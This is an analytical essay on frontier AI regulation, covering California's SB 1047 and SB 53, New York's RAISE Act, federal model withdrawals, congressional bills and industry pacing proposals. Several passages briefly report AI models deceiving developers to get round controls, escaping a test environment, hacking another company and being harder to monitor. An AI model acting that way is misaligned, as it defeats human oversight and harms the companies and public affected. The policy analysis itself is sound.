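The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. Its main prohibition barred developers from releasing a model or putting it to ordinary use inside the company if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, though they could still train and evaluate it. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage.

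The bill disregarded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in sources other than covered models. A developer therefore could not defend a release by showing that a rival's frontier model gave out the same information, a defense that Meta's word "uniquely" might have allowed.

Before training began, the developer had to be able to shut the model down promptly and publish a safety protocol that described when it would do so. Its requirements had to be specific enough that an outsider could easily check whether the developer had followed them. An independent auditor would review compliance every year from 2026. The attorney general could ask a court for an injunction. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could also fine the developer up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30 percent for later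 violations.

The ban was a standard in Kaplow's sense, since nobody had defined "unreasonable" in advance. But a court would have made the final judgment, whereas under most company policies the developer makes it.

The ban survived the negotiations in the legislature, but many of the provisions around it changed. An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes an earlier version with a Frontier Model Division, a state office that would review developers' annual certifications. Amendments in the California State Assembly placed the division under a new board, added outside audits from 2028 and removed an exemption from some of the duties. The final text kept the board, dropped the division and brought the audits forward to 2026. Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, emphasises that the bill was also changed to require only "reasonable care", the usual standard in common law,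 so developers would not have to prove that a model was safe. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could compare its protocol with those of companies with similar models, which would have helped every company if the whole industry was careless.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to which models it covered. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether the setting was risky. He wanted adaptable rules based on evidence, but agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading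 AI companies were in the state.

Newsom's veto message does not discuss the ban on release. Its criticism that the bill was not adaptable is only partly fair, since the bill required a state agency to update the computing threshold every year from 2027. But the agency could not lower the $100 million cost threshold, so the bill could not have covered the cheap models that worried Newsom. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which also sets its computing threshold at 10^26 operations and reserves its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. SB 53 covers small developers no better, so the argument about size does not explain why he accepted one bill and rejected the other. The absence of a release ban and audits from SB 53, and its far lower fines, probably mattered more.

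### What SB 53 penalises

The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, such as capability thresholds, safeguards, security and internal use. The law does not set capability thresholds or prescribe what a developer must do on reaching one, so a company whose framework contains no stop condition does not have to add one.

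California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, of which there are four kinds:

- failing to publish or submit a required document
- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework
- failing to report a critical safety incident
- failing to comply with the company's own framework

The last of these makes a voluntary limit legally binding as long as it stays in the framework. xAI's limit on dishonesty was still in its framework when the law took effect in January 2026, so the state could have sued if xAI had then released another model that exceeded it. xAI had removed the limit by July.

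A developer may lawfully weaken its framework. If the change is material, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but no one has to approve the change or accept the justification. If Anthropic's promise to pause had been part of a framework under SB 53, the company could have deleted it in February 2026 much as it did, by publishing a new policy with its reasons.

Like OpenAI's amendment procedure, the 30-day period allows a developer to release a model before announcing the change to its framework, but two other duties make this risky. At release the developer must publish a summary of the risk assessment it carried out under its framework, which readers could compare with the old limits. A company that left the old text on its website while following a new one might also be making a misleading statement.

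The fines are small, with a maximum equal to 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. A developer earning $10 million a day from a new model would make back the maximum fine in less than two and a half hours. A public lawsuit might well hurt the developer more than the fine, by driving away customers and giving other plaintiffs evidence.

Amendments weakened the bill in the last few weeks before it passed. According to the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly's final vote, they removed independent audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million, and limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

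That last change matters for events like the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Nobody was hurt, so the incident would probably be reportable under SB 53 only if OpenAI's models had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if a model's unrequested behaviour, or a critical failure of controls, demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. A model that breaks out of a test environment and hacks another company fits SB 1047's wording much more easily.

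Anthropic supported SB 53 and praised its reliance on disclosure "rather than the prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. The company argued that without the law, developers could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety programs to compete. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and gave competition as a main reason. The law can make such a retreat public but does not prevent it.

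### New York's ban and its repeal

New York's legislature passed a plainer ban in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, barred large developers from deploying any frontier model whose use posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by a model's own criminal conduct. The ban covered ordinary use inside the company as well as release. The attorney general could seek an injunction and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

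Governor Kathy Hochul responded with a complete rewrite. City & State (2025) reports that legislators at first could not accept a bill weakened so much, and that talks seemed to have stalled. Legislative leaders then secured some concessions, and Hochul signed the original act that December on the understanding that the legislature would replace it in 2026. The replacement, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the earlier article and closely follows California's law. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the new version removes the deployment ban.

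| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE Act as passed | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Independent audits | Every year | No | No | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Injunction against a developer listed as a remedy for safety violations | Yes | Yes | No | No |
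| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Cooley also lists an audit requirement and whistleblower protections among the provisions that Hochul's amendments removed. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 contains neither, so lawmakers must have dropped them earlier.

The original act was due to take effect in March 2026, 90 days after it became law, so its ban may have been in force for a few days before Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so in early December 2026 only California's law is in force.

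One firm prohibition remains in New York. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement, listing its names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and paid its share of the regulator's costs. Compliance is easy to check, but the rule does not depend on how dangerous the model is. The amendments may matter more because they create an office in the Department of Financial Services with broad power to write rules, including further reporting requirements. California gave no agency a similar power.

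### How Washington withdrew two models

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Just Security argued that the order could not lawfully have created one, because it invoked no statute authorizing one, and predicted that the courts would quickly block any attempt to impose one.

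On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew the models for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to check each user's nationality. They returned on 1 July. Lee (2026) reported in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was meanwhile waiting for government approval, and that OpenAI at first limited its release at the government's request.

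Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. Two think tanks that seldom agree had reached the same view. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) notes that its writer called the order an involuntary approval system when Trump signed it, and treats the two episodes as confirmation. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. Whatever the order's wording, a company that has watched a rival lose its best products for 19 days will probably treat the next request as an instruction.

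"Licensing" may still suggest too orderly a process, because a company that applies for a licence normally knows the requirements and can appeal a refusal. The administration reportedly completed its framework in early August and kept it secret. It was still refusing to release information in November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes case-by-case interventions without clear rules, which fits the facts better. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "arbitrary" and raises the suspicion that officials were acting on an older dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude.

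The government had thus shown that it could stop a model, but it had not published the conditions under which it would do so. Without published conditions, developers cannot build safeguards in time to meet them, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials acted on evidence of danger or on a grudge.

### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

The main frontier AI bill in Congress that year was the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced it on 23 July, with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. The table relies on BillTrack50's summary of the FRONTIER Act and on two accounts of Anthropic's leaked draft, Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill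 after a safety backlash* (2026) and Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026).

| | FRONTIER Act, July version | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it |
| Condition | An imminent catastrophic risk | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |
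| Outside evaluators | Need a licence | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| State laws on frontier AI | Overrides many of them | Overrides many of them, and stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

Anthropic's draft takes its figures from SB 53, but uses them to define when the government may act rather than which risks a developer must write about. It also replaces "material" with "imminent". If a model adds a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. Most people would call that risk material, but a court could easily find that it was not imminent, because the attack almost certainly will not happen in any given year. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power has the same weakness, but it matters less there because the Secretary can act first, and licensed evaluators must keep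 checking the largest developers' safeguards in any case.

Critics focused on how hard the draft would make it to block a model. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. He thought an order would probably be harder to get than under existing law.

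Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result, but the evaluator would still have a reason to be lenient, since one who reports bad news may not be hired again. Hashim also objects that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Because state laws would be overridden, only Congress could tighten the rules. But he credits the draft with good provisions on company security and with covering containment failures and automated AI research.

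An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft, telling Politico that it contained "sensible policies" that the company had advocated since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). After several days of criticism, the company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough". He promised to revise it and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other objections.

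Anthropic had good reason to want a court involved, after losing two products to an order that no judge had reviewed. The draft bars every agency and official except the Commerce Department from suspending a model, and requires the department to prove its case. This would protect all developers from arbitrary treatment, including those whose politics the next administration dislikes. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks the company had come to worry more about rules being enforced against itself than about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone.

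Anthropic's draft also places the burden of proof on the government, which would usually know far less about the model than its developer. The regulator would need a court's agreement to stop a dangerous model, and the model would stay available if the court was not persuaded. By contrast, under the American rule for failing banks, a regulator needs another agency's agreement to keep a critically undercapitalised bank open. A court could instead review an emergency order within days of the government issuing it, which would guard against abuse without leaving the model in use in the meantime.

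### Bills since the November elections

No AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. By early December, three serious bills on frontier AI were under discussion (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

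Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes the furthest of the three proposals, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have published a discussion draft of a SAFE AI Act. Hashim and colleagues consider Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive. None of the three would displace stronger state laws, although the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have displaced many. Any of them would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

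Anthropic's public position has shifted as well, with Amodei's November call for legally required safeguards and his five principles for pacing AI development.

The White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. California's legislators removed an audit requirement from SB 53 in September 2025 to get the bill passed. Illinois's legislature included one in its own bill, SB 315, shortly before the federal discussion draft of June 2026 did the same, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

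### Disclosure duties against a ban

The best argument for disclosure is that it has become law. Two legislatures passed bans on release that did not last, but the disclosure duties passed alongside them survived in later texts. Companies can also revise a published framework as evidence accumulates, without a new statute each time, which matters because Anthropic and Google have replaced their own thresholds so often. Disclosure also produces evidence. Without SB 53's incident reports and risk summaries, a state that later wanted a stricter rule would know much less about where to set it.

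But politicians' tolerance for bans seems to change over time. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 before any AI model had hacked another company, and Hochul's rewrite became law before the summer's break-ins. All three bills now before Congress include a power to block models. The veto and the rewrite are therefore weak evidence about what could pass in 2027.

Disclosure works well when a company would be embarrassed to admit what it is doing, but badly when the company has a respectable reason to go ahead, such as a rival's progress, and is willing to publish it. A developer could announce that its model is dangerous, explain that competitors are just as far along, weaken its framework, release the model and still comply with SB 53. A ban like SB 1047's would still apply, and a judge could reject the developer's explanation.

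A ban is hard to enforce because violations are hard to prove. Suppose the attorney general had tried to stop Astra under SB 1047. The state would have needed to show that the remaining risk was unreasonable, while OpenAI held nearly all the evidence and could point to its refusal rates and access restrictions. A court might have deferred to the company's experts or taken months to decide. Without audits and disclosure, officials might not have known they had a case.

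SB 1047 combined a deployment ban with audits and published protocols, and the combination was its main strength. The state could have used the audits and protocols as evidence in court that a developer had violated the ban. Removing the ban made the later laws easier to pass, but it left California with no clear legal consequence when a reported danger is real. A state official who reads an alarming risk summary in 2027 can fine the developer for breaking its own rules, but SB 53 gives the official no power to stop a release that follows them.

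## Speed limits and shared checkpoints proposed by the developers

While Congress was considering frontier AI bills in autumn 2026, the heads of the leading companies began calling for limits on how fast the whole industry's models improve. Each company's own framework had set limits only for that company's models, one model at a time.

### The endorsements of 12 September

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. The heads of three rival laboratories endorsed it within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details "need working through".

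None of the three statements included a threshold, a measure or a date. Altman went furthest, promising to match Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, their endorsements were a bid for regulation that suited them, or an election stunt.

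### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the break-in at Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

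He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling strong ones. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study those behaviours directly. He estimated that even an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk.

The essay proposed three steps. First, each company would give evaluators such as METR roughly the access an employee has, so that they could check whether the company kept its safety commitments. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei also accepted that a slowdown under the second step could last no longer than the American lead over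 China, since a longer one would put Chinese developers in front.

### The five principles

His second essay, on 30 November, turned the plan into an outline for legislation. The table sets out its five principles, the waiting period Anthropic adopted voluntarily, and the proposal OpenAI published the same day.

| Proposal | Trigger | Measure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | The start of training or internal use of a new frontier model | The company's assessment of alignment, monitoring and security | Complete the assessment, and disclose serious incidents |
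| Testing and auditing | Any frontier model | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders | Mandatory testing, with no pass mark given |
| Embedded evaluators | None, since access is continuous | The evaluators' judgement of the company's safety practices | None given |
| Speed limit | A frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" | None given | No use of the model to improve future models for 60 to 90 days |
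| Pacing the frontier | A model reaches a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security | Capability thresholds, with no levels given | Block training or deployment |
| Anthropic's voluntary waiting period | A model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" | None given | No use of the model in capabilities research for 14 days |
| OpenAI's shared thresholds | A model reaches the next threshold | Perplexity and other tests, with no levels given | Show that safeguards are sufficient before going further |

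Amodei also wants the government to be able to block the release, training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure that prevents "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". This is a considerable change from the draft bill Anthropic circulated in October, under which only a court could stop a model. He now also wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can add to.

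Zvi Mowshowitz supports Amodei on state laws, and on keeping companies liable for harm even when they comply with regulations. He mainly criticizes Amodei's essay for assuming its most important claim, that good choices can make the risks of AI "very small". Mowshowitz calls this a theory of alignment through "operational excellence" combined with moderate caution. He accepts that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but doesn't think the same approach will be enough for superintelligence.

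Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes a related objection in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He expects that making the risk very small would require an international agreement, because it would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. Amodei would presumably reply that a year or two, used well, is worth having even if no agreement is ever reached. The main dispute is over how long alignment research needs, and nobody has good evidence on it.

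### How much a waiting period would slow things down

The speed limit is the most precise of Amodei's principles. During the waiting period, a company could release a new model to customers if it met the other requirements, but it could not use that model to build the next one. An agency could lengthen the period substantially.

A fixed wait slows progress more when progress is already fast. If each generation of models takes six months to build, and the next cannot begin until the wait is over, a 14-day wait slows the pace by about 7 percent. If AI researchers cut the time per generation to 30 days, the same wait slows the pace by 32 percent, and a 60-day wait slows it by two thirds. These are upper limits, because staff can keep working with the previous model. By contrast, Google's early warning buffer gives less notice as progress speeds up.

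Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. For Anthropic's 14-day wait, the delays are about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. He stresses how uncertain these estimates are, and he generously assumes that the wait covers every small improvement to a model. By the same modelling, Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

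The mathematician Olle Häggström considers Anthropic's offer of a 14-day wait almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and Anthropic's promise to slowing down to 85. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations separate today's models from dangerously capable ones, in which case the waits would add up to 84 days at most. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that it could get longer. A short wait has some value as practice, because the company will find out which uses of a model are hard to switch off.

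A developer could get around the rule without openly breaking it. It could improve a model in ten steps of 3 percent, none "significantly greater" than the last, and end up with a model 34 percent better. It could use a half-trained version for research, since Anthropic's 14 days begin only after training. It could also describe the work as safety research, which often makes models more useful too. Embedded evaluators could catch much of this if they could read the logs of what each model worked on, but they would also need written definitions of "new model" and "capabilities research", because otherwise the company could reasonably dispute any violation they reported.

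Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Inspectors can measure computing power without first agreeing on whether a model is dangerous, and he doubts that the science of risk assessment can settle such disputes yet. But if training methods become three times as efficient in a year, a company with the same computers can still train a much stronger model, though it may find such improvements more slowly if the cap leaves it less computing power for experiments.

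### OpenAI's shared thresholds

*People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI, Altman and the company's president Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would "evolve" as confidence in safety improved and people became more capable. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards at each of a series of thresholds before going further. OpenAI wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, but has not said where the threshold lies or how a developer would pass.

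This is a stop condition that puts the burden of proof on the developer, and the first check could be demanding. OpenAI had reported in September that Astra was harder to monitor than the model before it. A rule against any loss of monitorability would have held Astra back, whereas a rule requiring "sufficient" monitoring might not have. Stephen Downes, who writes on learning and technology, read the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits (Downes 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*). That is too harsh on a first outline, but the limits are supposed to move with confidence in safety, and OpenAI has not said who will decide how much confidence is enough.

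### Perplexity as a trigger

OpenAI suggests using perplexity, together with other tests, to tell when a model has reached a threshold. Its chief scientist argued for this a week earlier (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of a text, and perplexity measures how well it does this on text it has not seen. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

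Suppose a test text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −0.69, −1.39, −0.22 and −0.92, which average about −0.80. Dropping the minus sign gives a log-perplexity of 0.80. Perplexity is *e* to the power of 0.80, or about 2.2, so the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens.

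overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's main figures. The last column converts each into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the correct token, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms and averages over tokens.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
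| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

Small differences in prediction scores go with large differences in ability, and nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. A limit of 0.70 would be exact, but whoever set it could only guess which abilities it would prohibit.

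In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz thanks OpenAI for publishing figures that help its competitors, and wants every lab to do the same. One of two obvious problems he sees is that perplexity measures only pretraining. By OpenAI's figures, pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Most of the gains came from later training and from teaching models to reason at length, so a perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score would have missed all of this progress.

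Mowshowitz's second objection is that companies' scores are hard to compare, partly because each company splits text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total log-perplexity of 76. If one company splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80, the first reports 0.76 per token and the second 0.95. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead removes this difference, but not differences from training on different data. He would start by comparing models within one company.

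Perplexity would also be easy to game, because it is much easier to make a model predict badly than to make it predict well. A developer could leave some code out of pretraining, so that the model's perplexity on a code test stays safely above the limit, and then teach it the missing code. Other tests might reveal this, which is a good reason to use several.

Verification is harder still, because OpenAI measures perplexity on its own internal source code, as KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains. Outsiders cannot repeat the measurement, and rivals cannot run it on their own models. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts that it is, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. A neutral body could keep a secret set of new texts and send evaluators into each company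 to test its pretrained models before any further training. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised the kind of access this would need, but the other developers would have to grant it too.

The measure has support among the people who might do the checking. Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a natural thing to track and set limits on. A colleague, speaking personally, was unsure it was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than computing power, which doesn't reflect gains in efficiency. Mowshowitz criticised Anthropic for preferring capability tests without naming a specific one.

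### The White House accord

The industry already had somewhere to discuss common limits. On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA, together with Brockman for OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that makes sure the company fixes any problems.

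The accord doesn't set a capability threshold or a speed limit, and none of the four layers requires a company to stop. It matters for pacing because the signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, and Altman has suggested that a discussion of perplexity could further that aim. The accord creates no legal duty. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start".

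### Whether sharing a limit makes it credible

OpenAI argues that a laboratory that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors, whereas under common rules each laboratory would know what its rivals must do. This addresses the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its promise to pause. But a shared limit also creates a new temptation to cheat, because a company gains most from breaking a rule that everyone else is keeping. The invented numbers below show what each outcome is worth to one of two developers.

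| | Rival keeps the limit | Rival breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps the limit | 3 | 1 |
| Developer breaks the limit | 4 | 2 |

The developer gains a point by breaking the limit whatever its rival does. If both reason this way, each gets 2 when it could have had 3. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement alone doesn't change the payoffs, but a penalty can. If a developer loses 3 points whenever inspectors discover a violation, it does better by keeping the limit as long as they discover more than one violation in three. A shared limit is therefore more credible than a unilateral one only if somebody can detect and penalize violations. Embedded evaluators might detect them, but neither Amodei nor OpenAI has specified a penalty in their outlines.

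The payoffs may be wrong. The companies' leaders say they fear a catastrophe, which would also hurt the company that caused it. If that fear lowers the value of being the only one to break the limit from 4 to 2.5, a developer that trusts its rival will keep the limit without the threat of punishment. It still needs a way to know that its rival is keeping the limit too.

Some developers can also lose ground under a shared limit. Suppose the limit is a log-perplexity of 0.70, and the leading developer is at 0.72 while another is at 0.78. The leader soon has to stop and prove that its safeguards work, and the other developer uses that time to catch up. A waiting period of equal length is fairer to the leader, though it sets back the company that relies most heavily on AI for its research more than the others. Developers outside the agreement gain ground under either rule. Sacks's objection about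 China therefore applies to a shared American limit as well as to a unilateral pause, and Amodei partly concedes the objection by putting a ceiling on the slowdown.

### The antitrust objection

Competitors who agree to hold back a product may be violating the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Eight days after the September endorsements, Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for agreeing to slow AI development. The consumers say the slowdown harms paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

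The complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The companies can answer that three executives did not make an agreement with a rival by praising his essay. That defence weakens with each step towards a common threshold, because the written terms needed to make a limit enforceable would also be evidence that the companies had agreed to it.

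In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao call the request for a waiver a ruse and propose a different structure for safety talks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked the contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether such cooperation needs special protection or whether existing law can already recognise genuine and narrow safety work. Courts would probably accept shared test methods more readily than an agreed delay. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let a society of engineers ban competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would endanger the public.

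Legislation would largely avoid the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a statute have not conspired to restrain trade. It could also penalize violations, which the voluntary proposals do not. An antitrust waiver would do less, because it would let the companies agree on a limit without requiring any of them to keep it, and an American waiver would not protect them in Europe.
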